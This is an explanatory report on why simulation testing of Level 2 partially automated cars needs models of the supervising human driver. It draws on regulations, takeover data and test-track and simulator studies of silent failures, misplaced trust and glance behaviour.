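# Driver models and human-machine interfaces in the testing of partially automated driving systems

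## What does the driver of a partially automated car have to do?

A partially automated car can for long stretches hold its lane, keep its distance and brake for traffic ahead, while a human driver watches it and corrects its errors. The car and driver exchange information and instructions through the human-machine interface (HMI), which consists of the displays, sounds, vibrations and controls in the cabin. Because safety depends on both the car and the driver, engineers who test such a car in a computer simulation also need to simulate the driver. They use a driver model, which is a computable description of what a driver perceives, decides and does. To judge a driver model, one must first know what the driver has to do.

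### Who watches the road

Most engineers and regulators sort driving automation into six levels, from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). The levels are defined in *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from SAE, an American engineering society. At Level 1, the car helps with either steering or speed. At Level 2, partial automation, it controls both on a sustained basis. At Level 3, conditional automation, it also controls both, but the driver has a different role. In a summary chart, SAE (2022) tells the Level 2 driver "You must constantly supervise" and the Level 3 driver "When the feature requests, you must drive".

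A Level 2 driver has to watch the road and act as the fallback, which means driving when the automation cannot continue. According to the table of roles in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, this driver supervises the system, decides when it is appropriate to use it, and immediately performs the whole driving task whenever the need arises. At Level 3, the automation watches the road and the human becomes a "fallback-ready user", who may look away but has to respond to a request to intervene. SAE defines such a request as a notification that the human should promptly begin or resume driving.

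United Nations rules call Level 2 systems Driver Control Assistance Systems, or DCAS. The main text, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), explains why only systems at Level 3 and above may let the driver stop watching. By definition, only those systems can manage every situation reasonably expected in the conditions they were designed for. A DCAS need not meet that standard, because the driver is there to handle the situations it can't.

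Under the SAE standard, a level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can be at Level 2 on one road and at Level 0 on the next. The level describes the role the design gives the human, whatever the human actually does. In SAE's example, a driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control (a Level 1 feature that keeps a set speed and distance) still has the role of driver and is neglecting it. Similarly, a Level 2 feature does not become Level 3 when the driver dozes off.

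In a typical Level 3 experiment, the participant reads or plays a game until an alert sounds, and the researchers time the response. A Level 2 driver should already be watching and may get no alert, so applying a Level 3 reaction time to Level 2 requires further justification.

### What is on sale

Hands-free Level 2 driving is an ordinary consumer product by late 2026. GM's *Everything you need to know about Super Cruise today* (2026) reports nearly 750,000 vehicles with Super Cruise, across more than 20 models in North America. Ford's BlueCruise is on 1.2 million vehicles and in use in 17 countries, according to Ford's *Designed for Trust* (2026). In Europe, BMW also has permission for hands-off motorway driving, as the Dutch vehicle authority RDW noted when it approved Tesla's system in April 2026.

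Tesla's system, which the company has renamed from Full Self-Driving to Tesla Assisted Driving, covers city streets as well as motorways. According to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026), nearly a dozen countries besides the Netherlands have approved it, an EU-wide vote is due on 15 December, and Tesla began sending the software to some cars in China on 4 December. In a letter titled *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), ETSC, a European road safety group, objects to hands-off use and to manoeuvres that the system starts by itself.

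All of these products leave the driver responsible for watching the road. A car's level of automation rises when the driver is allowed to look away from the road, not just to let go of the wheel. St. John and Householder (2026) reported in *From 'hands-free' to 'eyes-off'* that no passenger car in production allowed this in October 2026. Carmakers had discontinued a few small rollouts of eyes-off systems before then. GM and Ford both aim to sell such systems in 2028.

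### One drive on the motorway

Suppose a driver joins a motorway in a car with BlueCruise, and the system works as Ford describes. The driver presses the adaptive cruise control button on the steering wheel and sets a speed and a gap to the car in front. The hands-free icon is not showing yet, so the driver keeps their hands on the wheel. When the car enters a stretch of road that Ford has mapped for hands-free driving, the display turns blue, the hands-free icon appears, and a message reminds the driver to stay alert. The driver can then take their hands off the wheel.

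A driver using BlueCruise can nudge the wheel to avoid a pothole, and the car moves over within its lane while the system stays on. If the lane markings are so worn that the cameras lose them, the display shows "RESUME CONTROL", tones sound, and the driver has to take the wheel. The driver can go hands-free again once the markings improve. Tapping the brake or reaching the end of the mapped stretch returns control to the driver for good. A camera tracks the driver's gaze and head position throughout.

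The driver can switch the system on, override it and switch it off, and UNECE regulates each of these commands for DCAS. The system must be off at the start of every trip and may come on only through a deliberate action. It may start assisting only if the driver is in the seat and belted, and the car can monitor the driver's engagement. The driver must be able to switch it off at any time, and overriding the steering must take no more than 50 newtons of force, roughly the weight of a five-kilogram bag.

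Under the same rules, the effect of overriding the speed control depends on which pedal the driver uses. The car resumes control of its speed when the driver presses the accelerator and then releases it. If the driver brakes harder than the system was braking, the driver stays in charge of the speed until they take a separate action to restore the assistance.

The car, in turn, has to report its mode. UNECE distinguishes "off", "active" (the system is assisting) and "stand-by" (the driver has switched the system on, but it is not controlling anything). The car must also report manoeuvres it is carrying out or intends, failures it has detected, limits it has reached or is approaching, and any action it needs from the driver. It also checks that the driver is engaged. Both the display of the car's state and the check on the driver's state are part of the interface, so a simulation that includes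 only the display omits one of the two ways the car keeps the driver involved.

### Takeovers and silent failures

A takeover is the driver's resumption of control from the automation, whether or not the car asked for it. In the example of the worn markings, the car requested the takeover. If the markings were clear but a ladder lay in the lane and the car's sensors did not detect it, no tone would sound and the display would stay blue. This would be a silent failure, an automation error that the car does not warn the driver about. At 110 km/h the car covers about 30 metres each second, and the driver has to see the ladder, realise that the car is not going to react, and take over.

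Silent failures are an expected part of Level 2 driving. UNECE requires makers to document any limit that the system cannot detect and to explain to the authority why the system is still safe. Whatever the system does, including when it fails, must also remain controllable by the driver, allowing for the driver's reaction time. This requirement therefore depends on an assumption about human behaviour.

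The driver monitoring system helps keep the driver ready to intervene. It uses sensors and software to estimate from gaze, head posture or hands whether the driver is engaged. Driver-monitoring cameras are spreading well beyond hands-free cars. Shu (2026) reported in July, in *EU mandates driver distraction alerts in new cars*, that all new cars sold in Europe must now have a system that warns distracted drivers. If a driver using a DCAS stays disengaged, the system gives escalating warnings on a fixed timetable and stops the car if they fail.

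For the purpose of monitoring where the driver is looking, UNECE does not count the dashboard as relevant to the driving task, although many of the car's messages appear there. A more serious limit of driver monitoring is that the sensors register only physical signs. A driver who is watching the road but thinking about something else looks the same on camera as an attentive driver, and UNECE acknowledges that current systems cannot directly assess this kind of disengagement.

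### Overreliance and mode confusion

Overreliance means trusting the automation beyond what it can do, and supervising it less than it needs. According to UNECE, the better the system, the more the driver comes to trust it and the less the driver watches. Frequent errors keep drivers attentive, but a driver who sees only one error a year learns to stop watching, even though that error still requires them to step in. Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, reported that a US congressman had asked the federal road safety agency whether Tesla's driver monitoring works. The 43 cases show how far supervision can lapse, but not how often, since nobody counted the drivers who were awake. Resuming supervision can also be hard. In WardsAuto's *Tesla’s Full Self-Driving approved for public roads in The Netherlands*, an engineer at the British vehicle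 assessor Thatcham Research gave the opinion, not based on a measurement, that drivers have difficulty "coming back into the loop" after a long period of reduced engagement.

Even an attentive driver can make a different mistake, mode confusion, by believing that the system is in one mode when it is in another and so being wrong about who is doing what. *Start Driving Hands-Free with Super Cruise Driver Assistance Technology*, from the GM brand GMC, suggests how this could happen. Some recent models have both a hands-free mode and a hands-on steering assistant. A white hands-on icon can mean that the assistant is available or, on certain models, that it is already steering; on others the icon for active steering is green. The hands-free icon is also green, and lights up together with a bar on the steering wheel. A driver who remembers only that green means hands-free may let go too early.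 On some older GM cars, a blue icon means that the driver still has to centre the car in its lane, whereas a blue display in a Ford means hands-free driving is on. It would take an experiment to show whether drivers actually confuse these modes. The risk will grow if makers put Level 2 and Level 3 features into the same car, and UNECE already requires that drivers be able to tell the two status displays apart.

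### Where the testing happens

Engineers test partially automated cars in five main settings, which differ in how much of the car, the road and the driver is real.

| Setting | What is real | What a computer supplies | Is there a real human driver? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software simulation | At most the driving software | Car, road, traffic and driver | No |
| Hardware in the loop | Some components, such as the control unit | Everything around those components | Usually not |
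| Driving simulator | A person and a cabin | Road, traffic and the car's motion | Yes, often an ordinary driver |
| Test track | Car and road, with staged hazards | Little or nothing | Usually, a trained test driver |
| Public road | Everything | Nothing | Yes: a test driver before sale, customers afterwards |

Software simulation is the cheapest test method by far. GM's engineers can simulate a hundred years of driving every day, and can replay a scenario from the road with new software or altered details. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers connect a real car component to a computer that feeds it artificial sensor signals in real time, to find faults that appear only in the actual electronics. Neither method includes a driver unless engineers add one, and in pure software that driver can only be a model.

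At GM's technical centre near Detroit, hundreds of volunteers have sat in real cars inside a 360-degree driving simulator while staff recorded their eye movements, heart rate and stress. St. John and Householder describe how the researchers get people absorbed in the phone game Candy Crush and then try to pull them away from it. The staff also look at how many seconds a driver needs to take full control. They want drivers to take over when necessary but otherwise leave a capable car alone, so a needless takeover is also a finding. The game suits the eyes-off system that GM is preparing. Playing it in a Level 2 car would be misuse, and the takeover times measured this way come from drivers distracted in a way that the current Super Cruise is meant to prevent.

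Tests on tracks and public roads use real cars, and before a car goes on sale, expert drivers carry them out. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* reports more than 1,000 test runs and over 3,000 hours of testing on Tesla's system, in conditions including city traffic and extreme weather. This is substantial evidence about the car but weaker evidence about how ordinary drivers will behave, because a professional looking for errors is unlikely to doze off or misread the display.

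Once the car is on sale, ordinary drivers also provide data. According to RDW, nearly 40,000 Teslas had covered about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands with the system, without any relevant incidents. This is encouraging, but Dutch roads see only a few deaths per billion kilometres driven, so ordinary cars would very likely produce no death over that distance either. Customer data are better at showing common behaviour than rare events such as deaths. Ford noticed that BlueCruise drivers were taking the wheel beside large lorries to give themselves more room, and changed the software so that the car moves over slightly by itself.

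## Why must a simulated car contain a simulated driver?

Simulating a partially automated car separately from its driver usually fails, because much of the car's safety equipment works only through the driver.

### The loop between car and driver

When a car brakes for an obstacle, it slows down whatever the driver is doing, but a warning tone changes the car's speed or path only if the driver notices it, understands it, decides how to respond and does so in time. Likewise, the icons and coloured displays that show the car's mode affect safety only if they change what somebody does.

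The driver's action then changes the situation. If the driver brakes, the car slows down, the gap ahead stops shrinking, the speed control disengages and the display changes. The driver then responds to the changed road situation and display. Engineers call this a closed loop, since the output of each part is the input of the other. *A Framework for Analysing Driver Interactions with Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2013) sets out the loop as a computer program. At each step, the program calculates values from models of the environment, the car's system and the human's behaviour, in that order, and then starts again. The framework treats the behavioural model as "documenting the assumptions we make about the human user".

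An engineer who leaves the driver model out of a simulation still makes assumptions about the driver, but leaves them unstated. If the simulated car drives into something it failed to detect, the engineer has assumed that the driver never intervenes. If the engineer dismisses a hazard because the car gave a warning, or because any driver would have seen it, they have assumed that the driver always intervenes successfully.

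*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) illustrates how wrong a simulation can be if it assumes that the driver never intervenes. The study reconstructed 38 near-crashes from American roads, in each of which another car had cut in sharply ahead. With the driver's braking removed and the car kept at constant speed, the cars collided in 24 of the 38 cases, though the real drivers had avoided a collision in all of them. Level 2 drivers should not be expected to do as well, because these people were driving for themselves rather than supervising automation, and the study had selected events that ended without a crash. The opposite assumption, that the driver always intervenes in time, makes the car look safer than it is, and footage of Tesla drivers asleep refutes it.

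Replaying a recording of a real driver does not solve the problem either. Lemmer, Schwab and Hohmann (2023), in *The role of driver models in testing highly-automated driving*, explain that when recorded traffic is replayed around an automated car, the recorded drivers were responding to a situation that the new car has altered. The same problem applies to the person inside the car. A recording made in a car without a warning cannot show what the driver would have done on hearing one.

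There is also a slower loop that runs over weeks. According to *Driver Engagement* (Roig-Lafon and Deiana, 2023), drivers form their understanding of an assistance system from its instructions, its interface and warnings, and the way it controls the car. An engineer who makes the steering smoother without changing the display may therefore also change how closely the driver watches.

### Three uses of human models

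People who simulate automated driving use models of humans for three purposes, and tend to call all of them driver models.

One purpose of simulated drivers is to fill the road with traffic. The vehicle under test, known as the ego vehicle, needs other vehicles to follow, overtake and avoid, and their drivers have to react when it does something new. A traffic model only has to make their outward behaviour realistic. Calvert and van Arem (2020) point out in *A generic multi-level framework for microscopic traffic simulation with automated vehicles* that nearly all such models treat driver and vehicle as one unit that reacts by rule to things like the gap ahead. These models leave out what the driver perceives or thinks, and Calvert and van Arem concede that they normally don't need to include it.

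Engineers also use simulated drivers as a standard for judging automated systems. A human benchmark model represents a competent driver. Engineers run the same dangerous scenario twice, once with the automated system driving and once with the benchmark model, and compare the results. The UN rules for automated lane keeping, a Level 3 system, describe two such models. *A model library of driving behaviours*, published by CORDIS, the EU's research information service, describes a library of human driving models that the i4Driving project is building as a safety baseline for automated driving.

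The remaining purpose is to represent the supervisor, the person who sits in the ego vehicle while the automation drives. *Use of a cognitive simulation model of the driver* (Bellet, Bornard and colleagues, 2018) describes a virtual driver, COSMODRIVE, connected to a simulated car with simulated sensors and assistance systems. COSMODRIVE has a "virtual eye" that can look at the road or elsewhere. In one run, the eye is on the car radio while the lorry ahead brakes, so the model's internal picture of the road still shows the lorry far away.

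Overviews of the field often leave out the driver who supervises the automation. In *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior*, Mohammad, Mooi and Zgonnikov (2026) name two roles for human models in the virtual safety assessment of automated vehicles, as behaviour references and as simulated human agents, and their test case is merging traffic. The survey *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) covers traffic and benchmarks. Omitting the supervisor is reasonable for a vehicle that doesn't need one, but it becomes a problem when someone testing a Level 2 car uses one of these models as the car's driver.

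A traffic model sets the car's speed at every moment, whereas a Level 2 driver leaves the speed to the automation for most of the journey and has to judge when to take over. The model also doesn't represent a driver looking away from the road or misreading a display. Calvert and van Arem argue that human thinking matters much more once a car is only partly in control of itself. In their view, a transfer of control depends on too many factors for a single distribution of reaction times to capture.

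The same gap appears in *InterSim* (2026), a digital copy of a road intersection for driving experiments. A person and a driving algorithm connect to the ego vehicle at the same point. The algorithm reads the vehicle's state and sends back throttle, brake and steering commands, which is enough to replace one driver with another. To simulate a supervisor, it would also have to read the car's display, hear its tones, and be able to switch the automation on and off.

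A human benchmark model fails as a simulated supervisor for a different reason, which is that it is too attentive. Olleja and colleagues take "competent and careful", the UN's phrase for its benchmarks, to mean drivers who are not distracted, and they excluded near-crashes in which distraction had played a part. One of the two UN models responds to a car leaving its lane after a fixed 1.15 seconds, and then brakes if a collision is close enough. If that model supervised a Level 2 car, it would be watching the road during every silent failure. This repeats the assumption of perfect intervention, with a short delay added. A realistic supervisor model would also be unsuitable as a benchmark, because it is sometimes inattentive and a regulator should not approve an automated car for driving better than an inattentive person.

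*Driving Behavior and Safety Targets* (Olleja, 2026) states that an assistance system should be assessed by the combined performance of system and driver, because the driver shares the driving task and stays responsible. An automated system takes over the whole task, so it can be compared with a human driver.

### A stationary vehicle 150 metres ahead

Suppose a partially automated car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) towards a stationary vehicle 150 metres ahead. Its sensors do not detect the vehicle, so it neither brakes nor gives a warning. The time to collision, which is the time left before impact if speeds and paths do not change, is 5 seconds.

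If the driver brakes at 8 m/s², the car needs 30² ÷ (2 × 8), or about 56 metres, to stop. The car covers the remaining 94 metres in 3.1 seconds, so the driver must start braking within that time to avoid the crash. The table gives the outcome for several drivers, who can all first see the vehicle at 150 metres. The numbers are illustrative.

| What the driver does | When braking starts | Result |
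|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the simulation has no driver | Never | Hits at 30 m/s |
| Reacts perfectly, without any delay | At once | Stops 94 m short |
| Watches the road and takes 1.5 s to respond | After 1.5 s | Stops 49 m short |
| Looks away for 2 s, then takes 1.5 s to respond | After 3.5 s | Hits at about 13 m/s |
| Watches the road, but waits 2 s for the car to brake, then takes 1.5 s | After 3.5 s | Hits at about 13 m/s |

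The car, the road and the failure are the same in every row, but depending on the driver, the outcome is harmless, a crash at roughly 48 km/h or a crash at full motorway speed. An engineer who leaves out the driver gets the result in the first or second row, and most real drivers match neither.

A driver monitoring system that sounds a tone once the driver has looked away for 5 seconds would not help in this scenario, though it may in others. A driver who looks away for 2 seconds would never hear the tone, and even one who looks away for the whole approach would hear it only at the moment of impact.

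The designer might then make the tone sound after 1 second instead. If the driver looks back at the road half a second after the tone, braking starts after 3 seconds and the car stops 4 metres short. If the driver takes a full second, they look up at 2 seconds, as they would have without the tone, and the car still crashes at 13 m/s. The value of the earlier tone therefore depends on how quickly the driver reacts to it, which even a detailed model of the car cannot predict. A tone after every second of looking away would also sound very often. Olleja describes the "cry-wolf" effect, in which drivers ignore or switch off a system whose warnings they find excessive. A driver model that always responds to the tone in the same way would miss this effect.

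The driver in the last row never looks away, and crashes because they expect the car to brake. A gaze warning can't help such a driver at any setting, and a simulation can show this only if its driver model includes some form of trust. The 1.5 seconds also varies with the situation, so a serious driver model would calculate it from what the driver sees.

### From one event to a change in crashes

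An invented example cannot show how often such things happen, so researchers replay real crashes or near-crashes with one element changed, such as the warning or the driver. This method is called counterfactual simulation. *Counterfactual simulations applied to SHRP2 crashes* (Bärgman, Boda and Dozza, 2017) uses it on rear-end crashes from SHRP2, a large American study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving. *Toward Computational Simulations of Behavior During Automated Driving Takeovers* (McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues, 2019) adapts it for takeovers at Levels 2 and 3.

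The process has three inputs. The pre-crash data give the speeds, accelerations and distances just before the driver took corrective action. The driver model supplies the action. The third input is the algorithm under test, which may be a warning, an automatic brake or a complete driving system. The computer starts each event from the recorded data and simulates what happens next, using the algorithm and the driver model together. Simulating every event gives a prediction, such as the percentage of crashes the system would have prevented. Olleja calls the runs without the system the baseline and the runs with it the treatment, terms borrowed from medicine. Engineers can compare candidate algorithms using the same data and driver model.

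The prediction can only be as good as the driver model. Bärgman and colleagues tested how much this matters by simulating forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking in 34 crashes, using several different driver models. For the warning, the share of crashes avoided differed greatly between models built on different ideas of how drivers behave, but little between models built on similar ideas. For automatic braking, the choice of driver model hardly mattered, as one would expect if only the warning depends on the driver's response. A manufacturer could therefore make a warning look good or bad by its choice of driver model. The study covered only drivers in control of their own cars, and 34 crashes are too few to say how much either system would help in general.

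Well-chosen models can predict crashes accurately. McDonald and colleagues cite one simulation method that predicted the actual occurrence of crashes to within 3.5%. Work on driver models has continued since. The QUADRAE project set out to develop and validate driver models for virtual tests of safety systems and automation, according to Vinnova, Sweden's innovation agency. CORDIS reports that partners in another project, V4SAFETY, specified a probabilistic model of drivers' responses to forward collision warnings.

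Including the driver does not always make the car look worse. Bärgman and Victor (2020), in *Holistic assessment of driver assistance systems*, considered the worry that drivers look away for longer when adaptive cruise control and a driver-assist system are on. Confirming or dismissing this worry requires a simulated driver. They simulated rear-end crashes with the longer glances and with the protection that collision warnings and automatic braking provide. The protection almost completely outweighed the harm from the glances, even in simulations where the systems failed. They caution that limitations in the method affect its accuracy.

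### Would real participants be enough?

Instead of modelling the driver, engineers can put volunteers in a driving simulator, as GM does, and watch how they respond. This does not require a theory of human behaviour, and it is the better method for many questions, but it works less well when the outcome of interest is rare.

If 60 people each meet the undetected stationary vehicle once in a simulator and none of them crashes, the experiment rules out only crash rates above about 5%, at 95% confidence. With a true crash rate of 5%, the chance of 60 runs without a crash would be 0.95^60, or a little under 5%. If each of the 750,000 cars with Super Cruise met one such failure, a 5% rate would mean 37,500 crashes. To lower the limit to one crash in a thousand, the researchers would need about 3,000 participants without a single crash, and they would have to repeat the experiment whenever the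 designer changed the tone.

Using the same 60 people fifty times would not solve this problem. A participant who has experienced one silent failure will be watching for the next, and McDonald and colleagues found in their review that repeated exposure to takeovers significantly influences how long drivers take to respond.

A simulated driver can also run faster than real time, which a human participant cannot do. Lemmer and colleagues cite an estimate that approving a highly automated system by test drives would take more than 120 million kilometres at €2.65 per kilometre, or over €300 million for each version of the product. At an average of 50 km/h, the same distance takes 2.4 million hours to simulate in real time. Running the models ten times faster, in 100 parallel sessions, reduces this to 2,400 hours, or about 14 weeks. The estimate is for systems more automated than Level 2, but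 faster simulation shortens Level 2 testing in the same way. Bellet and colleagues give another reason for using a virtual driver, which is that it would be unethical to stage highly critical situations with human drivers.

A large number of runs can mislead, however. If researchers fit a driver model to 60 people and then simulate a million drives, the result still rests on data from 60 people. The extra runs reduce random error in the simulation, but they provide no information about unusual drivers who were not in the sample and who may be the ones who crash.

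Participants can also behave in ways that nobody has thought of, whereas a model produces only the kinds of behaviour that its makers put into it, in new combinations. Unless its makers had included these behaviours, a model would not have taken the wheel beside lorries, as Ford's customers did, or reproduced a driver's confusion over a green icon. Participants can also say afterwards what they thought the car was doing, and whether the warnings irritated them enough to switch them off. Bellet and colleagues, who have an interest in promoting their virtual driver, still want real users for the final validation, to check that a system is safe, suits drivers' needs and is acceptable to them.

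A simulator gives only a partial view of how drivers behave. In *Simulation-based Testing of Foreseeable Misuse by the Driver* (2025), which concerns automation above Level 2, drivers used a gaming steering wheel and pedals and pressed a button to take over. The simulator did not move, so they could not feel the car brake or swerve. Participants in a simulator also know that nobody will get hurt.

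Researchers need people to build the driver model. *Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles* (2024) put participants in a simulated car that followed the traffic ahead either aggressively or conservatively, and let them switch between automated and manual driving at any time. They lost part of a bonus for arriving late and all of it for speeding or crashing. The researchers then calibrated a driver model by choosing parameters that fit the moments when people stepped in. The rules counted a non-driving task as unsafe during manual driving, which suggests that the automated mode allowed one, so the participants were probably closer to Level 3 users than to Level 2 supervisors. With a calibrated model, engineers can run thousands of cases, more than participants could, and then bring people back to check the surprising ones. Bellet and colleagues connected their platform to a driving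 simulator for this purpose, so that real and virtual drivers can face the same scenario.

### Tests that need no driver model

Much of the testing of a partially automated car does not involve the driver's behaviour. For example, engineers need a good simulation of the fog, the vehicle and the camera to test whether the camera can detect a stationary vehicle in fog, and they need the control unit to test whether it keeps working after a signal is lost. Lemmer and colleagues note that when a test targets a single component, even the behaviour of other road users is secondary, and replayed recordings may be good enough.

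Some tests of the interface also belong here. To check that the display changes when the driver brakes, or that a tone sounds after exactly 5 seconds of looking away, an engineer can write a script that presses the pedal or turns the head at a set time. The script supplies an input and does not model what drivers do. Automatic emergency braking is close to this group, because the choice of driver model had little effect on it in the simulations by Bärgman and colleagues.

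Whether an engineer needs a driver model to interpret a measurement depends on how the measurement is used. Suppose a sensor test shows that a car travelling at 30 m/s detects a stationary vehicle at 80 metres. If the car brakes by itself at 8 m/s² as soon as it detects the vehicle, it stops with 24 metres to spare, which the engineer can calculate without a driver model. If the car only sounds a warning, the driver has to respond within those 24 metres, which the car covers in 0.8 seconds. To find out how many drivers would respond in time, the engineer needs a driver model.

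## What do real drivers do that a model has to reproduce?

A model of a Level 2 driver has to behave as people do when they supervise a car, but much of the research on takeovers comes from simulators and from Level 3. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) adds observations of 16,446 takeovers in ordinary Level 2 driving, by 364 drivers in 99 models of car.

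### How drivers take over in traffic

Each takeover in the set is a 20-second clip centred on the moment the system disengaged. The clip combines video of the road with data on the car's speed, the driver's use of the pedals and steering wheel, and the state of the automation. The clips come from openpilot, driver-assistance software that owners can add to their own cars. Openpilot was driving in about a third of them, while in the rest it only recorded as the factory system drove.

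Most of the takeovers were routine. About 60% came with a turn, a lane change or a stop at something like a red light, so a model that takes over only in emergencies would miss most of the takeovers in a normal journey. Wang and Zhou excluded these and analysed 6,206 takeovers in which the driver stayed in lane or kept following another vehicle. Drivers also disengage the system by accident. In interviews for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, a Tesla user said it is sometimes hard to show Autopilot that your hands are on the wheel without switching it off.

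In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act while the system was still on. The median interval between the driver's action and disengagement was 0.08 seconds, and it depends partly on each car's rules for switching the system off. The seconds after disengagement matter more for safety. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. In takeovers with braking, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. A simulation that counts a takeover as successful once the driver touches the brake would therefore stop measuring too early.

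Drivers braked harder when they were closing faster or had less time left. To see what prompted the more dangerous takeovers, Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 that their screening had flagged, for example because of hard braking or a small safety margin. In 43% the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle in its path, and in 11% another vehicle had cut in. In 13% the video showed a vehicle ahead that was missing from the car's logged data, appeared in it late or did not match it. Some of these may have been silent failures, but the logs do not record what the car's controller had detected.

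Wang and Zhou also studied when drivers take over from the automation. They estimated how a human driver would have handled the previous second of each approach and compared this with what the car did. They based the comparison on looming, the growth of an approaching object's image on the driver's eye, which they approximated as one divided by the time to collision. Drivers were more likely to take over when looming exceeded the estimated human level. If the time to collision was 9.1 seconds where a human driver would have kept it at 10, the odds of a takeover in the next quarter of a second were about 20% higher. Adding this measure improved the prediction of takeovers only slightly, because the speed and distance of the vehicle ahead already contain most of the same information.

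The released recordings contain no video of the driver, so they don't show where the driver was looking. A takeover clip exists only if the automation disengaged, so the dataset provides little information about drivers who should have taken over and didn't. People who install openpilot may also be more interested in automation than the average car owner.

### Watching the obstacle and hitting it

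Victor and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, studied drivers who fail to step in. They ran three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. In two of these, with 76 drivers, the car eventually headed for an obstacle that it would not avoid. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, went through the videos of those 76 drivers step by step.

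Each participant supervised a Volvo XC90 at up to 70 km/h for 30 minutes as it followed another car. A safety driver in the back seat simulated the automation, which performed almost perfectly. The researchers had told participants to watch the road and intervene when necessary, and had warned them that the car could not handle objects in the lane. Sixty of the 76 had classroom training on this. Participants who looked away for too long received reminders.

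The car ahead then swerved out of the lane, revealing either a rubbish bag or an inflatable car about 60 metres and three seconds away. Participants could already have seen the object from a crest about 11 seconds before reaching it. The Volvo neither braked nor warned the driver. Pipkorn and colleagues call this a system limitation and use "silent failure" only for automation that is not working as intended, but the driver faces the same problem in both cases.

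Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object, although all but one of the 76 had their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. Of those who crashed, about a third never put their hands on the wheel, about half never began to steer, and none braked. If a model gives every driver a reaction time, however long, every driver will eventually respond, so the model must also allow for drivers who watch a hazard and do nothing.

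The groups differed mainly in what they expected of the car. After the drive, participants rated how far they had trusted the automation to deal with the object. Of the 46 with high trust, 21 crashed, compared with none of the 26 with low trust. The low-trust group typically began steering 1.9 seconds before reaching the object, and the high-trust group 1.1 seconds before. Almost all who crashed said they had expected the car to act, despite what the researchers had told them.

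Pipkorn and colleagues acknowledge that participants gave these ratings after the event, and that someone who has just hit a rubbish bag may explain it by saying that they trusted the car. About 70% of those who crashed had also paid little attention to the road ahead during the 30-minute drive before the event, so the crashes may reflect poor supervision as well as misplaced trust.

The experiment shows that drivers who look attentive can still crash, and that instructions do not reliably prevent it. The 28% does not estimate how often drivers crash on real roads, because the researchers designed the event to be hard and participants knew they were in an experiment on a closed track. Even for this exact event, a sample of 76 is compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 39%.

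### Why eyes and hands are weak evidence of readiness

Many of the drivers on the test track failed to realise that the car needed help, and monitoring sensors cannot detect this failure because they register only physical signs.

Victor's team required 30 of the drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Nine of them crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 who had no such requirement. In the experiment that compared the two conditions directly, with 30 drivers in each, the hands-on group did not steer earlier. The groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit, but holding the wheel clearly did not solve the problem.

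Holding the wheel may help drivers more when the car steers wrongly than when it fails to brake. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an experiment by Llaneras and colleagues in which the car drifted out of its lane. More drivers dealt with the drift when the system required them to hold the wheel after they ignored reminders to look at the road. A driver holding the wheel can feel it turn and may resist by reflex, but gets no such cue from a car that drives straight at an obstacle. A model should therefore let hand position affect the driver's response more in steering failures than in braking failures.

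A simulator experiment at the University of Leeds more clearly separates seeing a hazard from acting on it. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), 48 people drove through a town at 30 mph, sometimes manually and sometimes supervising a hands-off Level 2 system. Pedestrians stepped into the road and oncoming cars turned across it, and eye-tracking glasses recorded when each participant first looked at them.

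Supervising drivers looked at the hazards about as early as manual drivers did, and at one harmless pedestrian even earlier. But they acted 0.6 to 1.1 seconds later, depending on the hazard, and at 30 mph the car covers about 13 metres in a second. Manual drivers often slowed or steered before a pedestrian had stepped out, whereas supervising drivers tended to wait until the danger was real. Supervising drivers were also less likely to react at all to pedestrians who stopped at the kerb.

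The instructions may explain some of this delay, because participants had to keep the automation on as much as possible, which gave them a reason to wait. But real drivers also have a reason to wait, since taking over means giving up the convenience they switched the system on for. Misplaced trust is unlikely to explain the delay, because the researchers had told participants that the system could not respond to any hazard.

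How the car responds to the driver's steering seems to affect this reluctance. IIHS, an American road safety institute funded by insurers, reports in *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) that drivers used to systems that switch off when they steer are less willing to steer or put their hands on the wheel in tricky situations than drivers used to systems that let them share the steering. A model calibrated on one make of car may therefore not suit another.

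### Where drivers look

Drivers look away from the road for longer when the automation is on, and the change is greatest for the longest glances. Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021), in *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, analysed glances around 290 occasions when drivers on ordinary highways switched Autopilot off in non-critical situations. *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements* (2022) reports the main comparison from that work. The average glance away from the road was only 0.3 seconds longer with Autopilot on than in manual driving, but the proportion of glances longer than 2 seconds was 425% higher.

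The average is therefore a poor guide to the risk. In the example of the stationary vehicle 150 metres ahead, a 2-second glance at the wrong moment turned a safe stop into a crash, while an extra 0.3 seconds would not have changed the outcome. A model that reproduces the average glance but not the long ones would make the car look safer than it is. The increase was greatest for glances down and towards the centre of the dashboard, and drivers did not compensate by looking at the road for longer between glances.

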